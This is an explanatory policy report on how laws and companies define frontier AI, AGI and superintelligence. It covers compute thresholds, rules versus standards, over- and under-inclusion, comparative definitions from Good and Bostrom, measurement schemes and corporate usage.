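# Defining frontier AI and superintelligence for law and policy

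## What a definition does in an AI law

Laws that single out the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) use definitions to specify which systems, companies or activities they cover. By August 2026, three US states had enacted safety laws for developers of "frontier" AI, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Some legislators also want to ban "superintelligence" before anyone builds it. An official enforcing any such law must eventually decide whether it applies to a particular model. If it does, the developer may have to give the government a report or a safety plan, or stop work. If it does not, the official has no power over the model under that law, even if she finds the model worrying.

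### The terms

AI is the widest term in these laws. Congress defined it in an act of 1 January 2021, and the definition is now at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2022) defines AI as a "machine-based system" that can, for objectives that people have set, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It adds that such systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options for information or action. The definition doesn't depend on how capable the system is, so it covers both a program that recommends films and a model that can plan a cyberattack.

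Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches human ability across most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all of it. Writers place the boundaries differently. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) describes AGI as systems that "achieve or exceed" human performance over a wide range of cognitive tasks, so a superintelligence would also count as AGI. *Superintelligence* (Vallotton, 2025), a Swiss defence ministry report, reserves the term for AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all domains. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, puts both on one continuum of machine intelligence. A continuum gives legislators no obvious place to set a legal threshold, though it may well be the right picture for science.

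Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and each law or framework draws the line differently. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an influential early definition: highly capable foundation models (large models that serve many different purposes) that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Under that definition, a model counts as frontier because of the harm it might do, and its capability ranking is only a clue. Official usage is also changing. Since 29 September 2026, under Executive Order 14434, the US executive branch has called all AI "Super Intelligence", a term that covers far more than superintelligence.

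### Scope and trigger

A definition can set a law's scope, which determines the cases the law covers, and can also act as a trigger, which activates a particular duty or ban for some of those cases. Schuett divides scope into what a law regulates, whom it regulates, where it applies and when it starts to apply. Most of the argument about AI definitions concerns what the law regulates, but a company can also fall outside a law because it is too small or is in a country the law doesn't cover.

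The definition in 9401(3) does little more than set scope. It applies "in this chapter", which concerns federal support for AI research, training for students and workers, and coordination among agencies. A company has no obligations under the chapter merely because its product fits the definition. A broad definition does little harm here, since the worst likely result is that an ordinary statistics project gets money meant for AI.

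Other lawmakers then borrow the wording for other purposes. Presidents Biden and Trump put the 2021 definition into six executive orders between 2023 and 2025, according to *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook from the policy programme Aspen Digital. The text came from a 2019 recommendation of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The handbook identifies gaps in the definition, including the absence of the word "generate", which the drafters had little reason to include two years before ChatGPT. It also criticises the OECD's later revision as too broad, because it covers traditional weather forecasting systems built on the equations of physics, which hardly anyone regards as AI. Congress wrote an older definition for the Defense Department in 2018, and the handbook notes that such wording,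 made for budgets and organisation, causes trouble when regulators need precision.

Drafters usually keep the broad definition to set the law's scope and add a narrower one to determine when its duties apply. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 defined an AI system about as broadly as the OECD does, but reserved its main duties for "high-risk" systems, which make consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. In the online edition of the handbook, Garcia, Tursman and colleagues write that these companion terms "often do the real work". So an official who reads only the definition of "artificial intelligence" will learn little about who has to do what.

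### Target and proxy

A trigger is meant to catch something that worries lawmakers, called the target. For frontier AI, the target is usually a dangerous ability, such as giving an amateur serious help with a biological weapon. These abilities are hard to observe, so many laws use a proxy, which is something easier to measure that tends to go along with them. The usual proxies are training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model), the cost of training, and the size of the company.

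*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold becomes a less reliable measure of capability over time. Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk because risk also depends on circumstances outside the model, including who can use it and with what safeguards. Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that developers now combine several models with other software, and that the combined system's abilities come partly from that software and the computing power that runs it. A count of training operations does not include these contributions.

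Attaching a legal duty to a number also gives developers a reason to stay below that number, which then becomes a worse guide to what they have built. Economists call this Goodhart's law. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a companion paper from the same institute, treats it as part of a wider pattern in which careless drafting or a change in technology breaks the connection between a proxy and its purpose, leaving the rule useless or harmful.

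A law that names its target directly may be hard to apply. A ban on "dangerous models" would state exactly what lawmakers care about, but developers and officials would disagree over which models it covers.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish a rule, which draws a fixed line, from a standard, which requires judgement in each case. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, contained both a rule and a standard for the term "dual-use foundation model".

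The standard came first and described a model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that showed high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. One example was a model that substantially lowered the barrier for non-experts to make chemical or biological weapons. Someone has to judge what "high", "serious", "easily" and "substantially" mean. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences, and was meant to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. An engineer can check a model against the rule in an afternoon, using the training records. The lower figure for biology shows how drafters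 can make a compute threshold track danger more closely by setting it lower where they expect more danger.

A rule lets a company know whether it has a duty before it spends any money. But if the rule sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a model just under it is exempt even if it can do everything the drafters feared. A standard can cover that model, but the company may learn of its duty only when an official decides the case. *Legal Considerations* warns that uncertain companies either do more than the law requires or break it unintentionally. US courts limit how vague a statute can be. As Schuett recounts, the Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute is invalid if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning".

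Companies have even less guidance when there is no published test. Americans for Responsible Innovation claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". If that is right, developers can't check their models against the criteria or use them to challenge a decision.

A law can also combine the two forms. The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and according to Third Way, a US think tank, the European Commission can designate individual models below it based on their abilities. The threshold makes ordinary cases easy to decide, and designation covers some of the models it misses. Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, notes that the Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware become more efficient.

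### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulating, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do. Schuett takes both ideas from the literature on regulation and judges whether a case needs regulating by the law's own objective. The same wording can therefore be too broad for one law and about right for another.

Suppose ten models exist and three are dangerous. Legislators set a training compute threshold. Four models exceed it, and two of those are dangerous.

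| | Dangerous | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the line | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Below the line | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| All | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The line produces three errors. Two of the four regulated models are harmless and are regulated needlessly (over-inclusion), and one of the three dangerous models goes unregulated (under-inclusion).

Moving the compute threshold trades over-inclusion for under-inclusion, or the reverse. Suppose the dangerous models rank first, fourth and seventh by compute. A threshold low enough to cover all three also covers four harmless models, which makes four errors of over-inclusion. A threshold that covers only the largest model burdens no harmless models but misses two dangerous ones. That makes two errors, the fewest possible in this example, so the higher threshold is better if all errors count equally.

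A simple count of errors, however, gives a needless report the same weight as an unregulated source of weapons advice. If missing one dangerous model does as much damage as ten needless burdens, the high line does damage equal to 20 needless burdens, the original line 12 and the low line 4, which reverses the order of the three lines. The order may reverse again if the law imposes a ban instead of a report, because a needless burden then means that nobody may build a useful model. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the legislators would need a better proxy, one that ranked the dangerous models higher.

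The example is unrealistic in one respect, because we already know which three models are dangerous. An official who knew that would not need the line.

Researchers can sometimes estimate a legal definition's errors by comparing it with a separate assessment of risk. Bello y Villarino and colleagues did this for automated decision-making in the government agencies of New South Wales, Australia. Three-fifths of the systems that rate as high-risk under the state's own assessment framework fall outside the EU's definition of AI. This suggests that a government might miss many high-risk systems if it oversaw only the automated decisions covered by that definition. It doesn't show how well the definition works in the EU, which did not write it for Australian agencies. Garcia and colleagues argue that some laws would do better without any definition of AI, since discrimination and unsafe products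 are harmful whatever technology lies behind them. A law on superintelligence has much less room to omit a definition, because its purpose is to regulate the technology itself.

### Questions to put to a definition

For any definition, it helps to ask what it measures, who measures it, when, and what follows from the result. A definition may measure a property of the model, of its use, or of the company behind it.

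The developer often decides whether a model meets the definition. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, relied on training cost "as reasonably assessed by the developer". Under other laws an agency decides, and in a dispute a court has the final say. Courts in the United States gained more of this power in 2024, when the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Congress can still write a general definition and tell an agency to fill in the technical detail, so Garcia and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, a requirement that *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2024) calls lenient in practice, though the Court may tighten it.

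What a law can measure depends on when it applies. Before training, a developer can estimate a model's compute and cost but cannot test its abilities. The developer can test the model before release, but some uses and harms appear only afterwards. A law meant to prevent a system from being built therefore cannot wait for proof of what the finished system can do. For AGI, Schuett suggests defining abilities that could lead to it, such as recursive self-improvement, which he words as an agent's ability "to iteratively improve its own performance". Read literally, that wording covers a program that learns chess by playing against itself, so these earlier abilities also need careful definition.

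The placeholder threshold in Executive Order 14110 was based on the number of operations used in training. Developers could count these themselves and estimate the total before training began, which mattered because the order also covered companies that had only shown an intent to develop such a model. Companies covered by the order had to report to the federal government, a fairly light consequence for a harmless model that happened to exceed the threshold.

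## Superintelligence defined by comparison with humans

A comparative definition identifies a system by comparing its performance with that of humans. Nearly all definitions of superintelligence are comparative. The best-known wordings come from a few speculative texts about the future, published between 1965 and 2014 and written without statutes in mind.

### The original texts

The earliest definition is by the mathematician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) puts this in logical form as the condition that the machine far surpasses every human in every intellectual domain. So it has to beat the best chess player at chess, the best diagnostician at diagnosis,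 and so on for every intellectual activity, and losing to a human at any one of them disqualifies it.

I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that such a machine would be built before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his guess that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" seems more plausible now that leading AI models are neural networks.

*Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991), from the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association, used a looser test, that a machine be "significantly more intelligent than any human being". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the idea to a much larger audience with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and thought it might come from computer networks, brain-computer interfaces or biology as well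 as from AI. He gave no formal definition, but distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which would be more than speed. To illustrate, he imagined a dog's mind running at high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of it would add up to any human insight.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the definitions that most people now quote. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including wisdom and social skill. It could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they aren't intellects and they do much worse than a single brain in many fields,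 for example at holding a real-time conversation.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually ...". Two of the three forms it describes are speed superintelligence and quality superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", as humans are compared with chimpanzees. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) concludes from this distinction that an AI on restricted hardware might think no faster than a person and still be superintelligent in quality.

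A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Bostrom's 1998 definition excluded organisations, but under this 2014 definition one could qualify if it improved enough. His example is a planet with a million times Earth's population. If one person in ten billion is a genius on Newton's level, 700,000 such geniuses would be alive there at once.

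A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, objected that genius does not grow in proportion to population. Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and produced Newton, and today's far greater number of trained composers has not produced a thousand Mozarts. Others answered that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The disagreement matters for AI because developers can run many copies of one model, and nobody can reliably say how much cleverer a million copies are than one.

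### The intelligence explosion

Good also used his definition to argue that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, since it surpasses people at every intellectual activity and designing machines is one of them. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quoted the passage and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequence. In Vinge's view, such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

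The conclusion needs more than the definition provides. A machine could be far better than any engineer and still find its own successor too hard to design. Bostrom's book deals with this by making the rate of improvement depend on two quantities:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into making a system more intelligent. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) explains recalcitrance as the system's resistance to improvement. Suppose the system does the work itself, so optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, the two effects cancel and intelligence rises by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance quadruples each time intelligence doubles, each doubling takes four times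 as long as the one before. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" occur, but all three outcomes are consistent with his definition.

In 1998, Bostrom gave another argument that did not depend on the machine's design ability. Even if nobody improved the software, faster processors would make a human-level AI think faster. Engineers could also copy a skill from one AI to another without repeating the training, which they cannot do with people.

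The argument depends on only one of the activities in Good's definition. A machine that excelled at AI research but wrote poor poetry could still start an intelligence explosion, and Bostrom's book allows for a system that crosses the threshold in computer science alone. Lawmakers who fear an explosion, or the decisive strategic advantage it might give one country or company, could therefore act too late if they waited for a machine that met the full definition.

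### Four choices

A comparative definition of superintelligence has to specify which humans to compare with, how many tasks to include, how large the margin must be, and whether to measure ability or economic output. Legal scholarship has begun to combine ability and economic output. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) uses the term for AI agents that "can generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities".

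| Definition | Which humans | How many tasks | Margin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | The best person at each activity | All | "Far" | Ability |
| Vinge, 1993 | Not specified | Not specified | Much faster (weak) or profoundly different (strong) | Ability |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much" | Ability |
| Bostrom's book, general definition | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" | Ability |
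| Speed form | A human mind | Everything a human mind can do | Several orders of magnitude | Speed |
| Collective form | Any current cognitive system, including organisations | Many very general domains | "Vastly" | Ability |
| Quality form | A human mind | Not specified | "Vastly" | Ability |
| Kolt, 2026 | Humans | Cognitive tasks and economic activities, "generally" | None beyond outperforming | Ability and output |

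Elsewhere in the same book, Bostrom describes superintelligence as outperforming "the best current human minds" across "many very general cognitive domains". This wording raises the standard of comparison from "humans" to the best human minds, and reduces the domains from "virtually all" to "many". The difference is tolerable in a work of philosophy, but in a statute the two wordings might cover different machines.

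*Keep the Future Human* (2023) criticizes the term "human-level AI" for leaving open which humans and which capabilities it refers to. A system may outperform a typical adult at most desk work and still do worse than specialists in every field. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) points out that a single AI could in principle combine skills that no one person has time to learn. Such an AI could outperform every individual on average, though perhaps not humanity acting together. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) questions whether machines should be compared with isolated individuals at all, since people solve many problems in groups.

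The comparison also depends on whether the humans may use tools. In 1993 Vinge thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test then existing. If the humans may use a computer or another AI, the standard for superintelligence rises whenever those tools improve.

Which systems count as superintelligent depends partly on how many tasks they must do better than humans. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, though no one wants to ban calculators. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the term "savants" for systems that greatly exceed humans in only one or a few domains. According to *AI as IA* (2025), Bostrom allows the phrase "domain-specific superintelligence" for the same systems. A carelessly drafted law about superintelligence could therefore cover a calculator or a protein-folding program.

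Whether a machine exceeds humans in "virtually all" domains can depend on how the domains are divided. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* illustrates a superintelligence with a machine that exceeds humans in 17 of 20 domains, or 85 per cent. If a regulator reads "virtually all" as at least 90 per cent, the machine falls short. If someone then merges the three remaining domains into one, the same machine exceeds humans in 17 of 18, or 94 per cent, and qualifies.

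Speed is the only form of superintelligence with an obvious unit for measuring the margin over humans, and Bostrom's threshold for it has risen. In 1998 he assumed that processors double in speed every eighteen months, and thought that "a few more doublings" would turn a human-level AI into a "weak superintelligence", his term then for a human-like mind that runs much faster. Four doublings would take six years and make the machine 16 times as fast as a person. His later book *Superintelligence* sets the threshold at something like "multiple orders of magnitude", which means at least a hundredfold, or about ten years of doublings at the same pace. Quality has no comparable unit. *Superintelligence 5* observes that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact online ten times sooner, but that it isn't obvious what multiplying the quality of someone's thinking by ten would mean.

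**Ability or output.** OpenAI's charter, which Kolt quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Economic output is an attractive measure because statisticians already collect figures on wages and production. But output depends on prices, regulation and customers' trust as well as ability. A hospital may refuse to use a system that diagnoses better than its doctors, and a firm may replace its staff with a system that does the job worse but is cheaper. An output test would register the cheap system before the more capable one. It would also give little weight to abilities such as political manipulation or breaking into computers, which matter to security officials but earn little lawful income.

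Apart from Kolt's, which covers only AI agents, the definitions in the table don't address whether the machine acts on its own. A machine that only answered questions could meet Good's definition, but anyone worried mainly about losing control would want to know whether it could also pursue goals without supervision. *Keep the Future Human* defines AGI by three properties, autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above top human level.

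### Attempts at measurement

The most ambitious attempt removes humans from the definition altogether. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything the agent has observed so far. Each μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game, that responds to those actions with observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate, with total reward limited to 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for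 each extra bit of complexity, so simpler environments count more. Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's score.

If there were only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 4 bits, their weights would be 1/4 and 1/16. An agent A that earns 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one would score 0.2125, while an agent B that earns 0.4 and 1.0 would score 0.1625. A's score is higher even though B's unweighted average is higher, because the simple environment counts four times as much.

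Nobody can calculate the full score. To find K(μ), a researcher would have to show that no shorter program generates the same environment. Some of the shorter candidates may run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all the programs that do. The set of environments is also infinite, and the program lengths depend on the programming language. Researchers can approximate the score with a finite sample of environments, but choosing the sample brings back the problem of deciding which tasks count.

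The formula also produces strange results when applied to people. *Human ≠ AGI* argued in 2020 that AI was already smarter than any human if performance is averaged over all possible problems, since each person can learn only a small subset of domains. Most possible problems are of no use to anyone. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" excludes them, but a court or an agency would still have to decide which domains are of interest.

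*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, returned to comparison with humans. It places systems on a grid of performance and generality, which distinguishes a system that is excellent at one task from one that is mediocre at many. The performance levels above "no AI" are as follows.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
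| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (superintelligence) |

Morris and colleagues place superintelligence in the table cell for superhuman performance and general scope. Their percentiles give testers a checkable standard for which humans a system must outperform, at least for tasks that many skilled people perform. The percentiles do not measure the margin, since a system that narrowly beats the best person and one that beats her a thousandfold both outperform 100 per cent of humans. A system could therefore meet this definition without meeting Good's, which requires it to "far surpass" humans. Morris and colleagues also left open which tasks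 belong in the test and how many of them a system must pass.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It specifies the tasks for this comparison using a list of abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model that psychologists developed from decades of human test results. The list has ten parts, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning on new problems, working memory, visual processing and speed, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 per cent.

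The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics, up from 4 points for GPT-4, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such a gap, for instance by giving a model a very large amount of text to consult instead. Because the total weights every ability equally, a model that could not store any new long-term memories could still reach 90 per cent, and a law triggered at that score would treat it as nearly equivalent to an educated adult. The scale is also too short to measure superintelligence, because it stops at 100 per cent and a model gains no points for doing mathematics better than any mathematician.

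### Is there such a thing as general intelligence?

All these measures assume that it makes sense to group performance on many tasks under a single name. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, disputes this in *Debates on the Nature of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024). She writes that people in AI often treat intelligence as a quantity that engineers can scale up, while many researchers who study human and animal minds see it as a collection of abilities adapted to particular bodies and surroundings. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* similarly objects to a "parochial" scale with a mouse at one end and Einstein at the other. *Don't Fear the Reaper* says that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a quantifiable way.

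Some evidence supports a general factor of intelligence in people. Those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number. But the pattern describes how people differ from one another, and a machine's abilities need not follow it. GPT-5's combination of scores in mathematics and memory would be very odd in a person.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things from AI, and makes choices about values look like technical ones. For example, deciding that memory should count as much as mathematics in a total score is a judgement about what machines are for, which better testing will not settle.

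Defenders of the term can reply that a vague boundary still leaves clear cases. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, yet some people are clearly bald. Similarly, a pocket calculator is clearly not superintelligent, and the machine Good described would be. Bostrom takes this approach in his book, where he leaves some vagueness in "much faster" and trusts readers to interpret it sensibly.

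The reply is stronger for superintelligence than for AGI. If a machine beats every human in every domain, it comes out ahead whatever positive weights anyone gives the domains, so nobody has to agree on a single scale of intelligence. The weights matter when a machine wins in some domains and loses in others, as present models do. This helps explain why experts read the same evidence so differently. Within months of GPT-5's 57 per cent score, *Does AI Already Have Human-Level Intelligence?* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) argued that it does.

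Clear cases of superintelligence are less useful to a regulator than to a philosopher. If the law is meant to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, regulators have to act while the most advanced machine still outperforms humans in only some domains. At that stage, whether the machine counts as superintelligent can depend on which tasks are chosen and how they are weighted.

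## How AI companies use the word superintelligence

AI companies first wrote about superintelligence as a danger to prepare for, and later as something they meant to build. Few have defined it precisely enough for a regulator to use the definition. OpenAI and Microsoft did have to define AGI, because under their contract from 2019 to 2026, its arrival would have ended some or all of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

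### From warning to company goal

OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 never mentions superintelligence. It defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In it, OpenAI promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI more loosely, as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", and doesn't mention work or autonomy.

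Six months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), in which three of its founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, described superintelligence as future AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* pointed out that they did not define the term any further. The founders did write that within ten years AI might exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. The expert-skill criterion is close to the Charter's definition of AGI, so the boundary between AGI and superintelligence is unclear.

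Altman and his co-authors called for regulation by an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new authority would inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or computing resources, and could restrict how the developer deployed the result. They wanted no licences or audits below the threshold, and they compared the risks of the systems then available to those of other internet technologies. The proposal would therefore not have covered ChatGPT as it was in 2023.

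Six weeks later, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and Jan Leike wrote that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, that it might arrive within the decade, and that nobody knew how to control it. They promised their new team 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far, and invited machine-learning researchers to apply. In a footnote, they explained that they wrote "superintelligence" instead of "AGI" to "stress a much higher capability level". Their plan depended on this difference, because the team would build an automated researcher of roughly human ability, then run it at great scale to work out how to control systems much smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left.

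The following month, Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever was founding a company called Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross. The company's website describes a safe superintelligence as its one goal and one product and claims that superintelligence is "within reach", but doesn't define the term. The page is mostly a recruitment notice that offers engineers freedom from management and product cycles. This language also appealed to investors. Sequoia Capital, a backer, repeats the company's slogan on its own site. Before it had anything to sell, Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion in March 2025, at an estimated valuation of $30 billion.

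Altman also made superintelligence OpenAI's goal. In *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) he wrote that it might be "a few thousand days" away, and argued for much more computing power and energy. Three thousand days from then would end in late 2032. In *Reflections* (January 2025) he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it, and in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) he called OpenAI a superintelligence research company. He gave no test for superintelligence in any of the three essays.

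### Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba in 2025

Mark Zuckerberg named a division Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025 and explained his aims in a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, on 30 July. The letter does not define superintelligence. Zuckerberg believed it was in sight because Meta had begun to see "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves, though he gave no measurements. He wanted everyone to have a personal superintelligence that would help them reach their goals and be better friends, probably through devices such as glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. He wrote that other companies wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on a "dole". A very good assistant would fit his description of the product, even if it did not far exceed humans at nearly everything.

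Zuckerberg published the letter just before Meta's quarterly results. TechSpot noted that it gave few details of any product. *Meta*, by the market research firm Forrester, treats the letter as the latest reinvention of a company that had already moved from social media to the metaverse. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, asked why the pitch felt so underwhelming compared with the money Meta was spending.

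The one warning with practical consequences in Zuckerberg's letter was that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released for anyone to download and modify. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, read this as a sign that Meta might release fewer. Safety and commercial motives are hard to separate here, because a company that keeps a model to itself can also charge for it.

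Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, gives a fuller definition in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He defines AGI as the point at which AI matches human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as the point at which it goes far beyond that. He says his new superintelligence team will build something different, "humanist superintelligence", which tends to specialise in one domain, has limited autonomy and stays under human control. His main example is medicine, where he reports that a Microsoft system got 85 per cent of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s diagnostic puzzles right, while doctors reach about 20 per cent at best.

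That is a wide margin, but in a single field, so the diagnostic system is far from meeting Bostrom's general definition. A shorter announcement on the same day, *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision*, defines humanist superintelligence as advanced AI designed to remain "controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity". This definition describes how the system should behave and specifies its level of ability only as "advanced".

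Suleyman also warns against acceleration at all costs, calling it "a crazy suicide mission" in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025). In his essay, which ends with an invitation to apply for jobs, he writes that nobody he has met can explain how to contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than its makers.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, used the word "superintelligence" to explain a spending plan. In a September 2025 speech (available in English in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*), he defined AGI as a system with human-like general cognitive abilities, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that "surpasses human cognition" and can improve itself. He expected AI to develop in three stages. It first learns from human writing, then acts in the world with tools, and finally learns from raw data about the physical world and upgrades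 its own design. Wu placed the industry in the second stage.

He tied this to a three-year investment of 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) in AI infrastructure and a tenfold rise in the energy use of Alibaba's data centres between 2022 and 2032. He also predicted that only five or six cloud platforms worldwide would be able to meet the demand, and Alibaba sells one of them. According to *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), a commentary by someone who watched the speech, no major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted ASI before.

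Anthropic has preferred the term "powerful AI." In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that "AGI" was imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction. He used "powerful AI" to mean a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do at a computer, and running as millions of copies at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. That is more specific than anything Zuckerberg or Safe Superintelligence has offered. Some readers of Bostrom would call such a model a superintelligence, but an official who searched company documents for that word would miss Amodei's description.

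### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and provided computing power in return for access to its technology, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. OpenAI called what it was licensing "pre-AGI technologies". If it achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its access. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* says the clause was meant to prevent commercial exploitation or abuse of such a system, and that OpenAI's own board could declare that AGI had arrived.

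The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's case against Altman. It defines AGI in almost the same words as the Charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* (Jin, 2025) reports that some Microsoft executives thought the clause arbitrary and unenforceable. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, accepted it because Microsoft was so far behind in AI.

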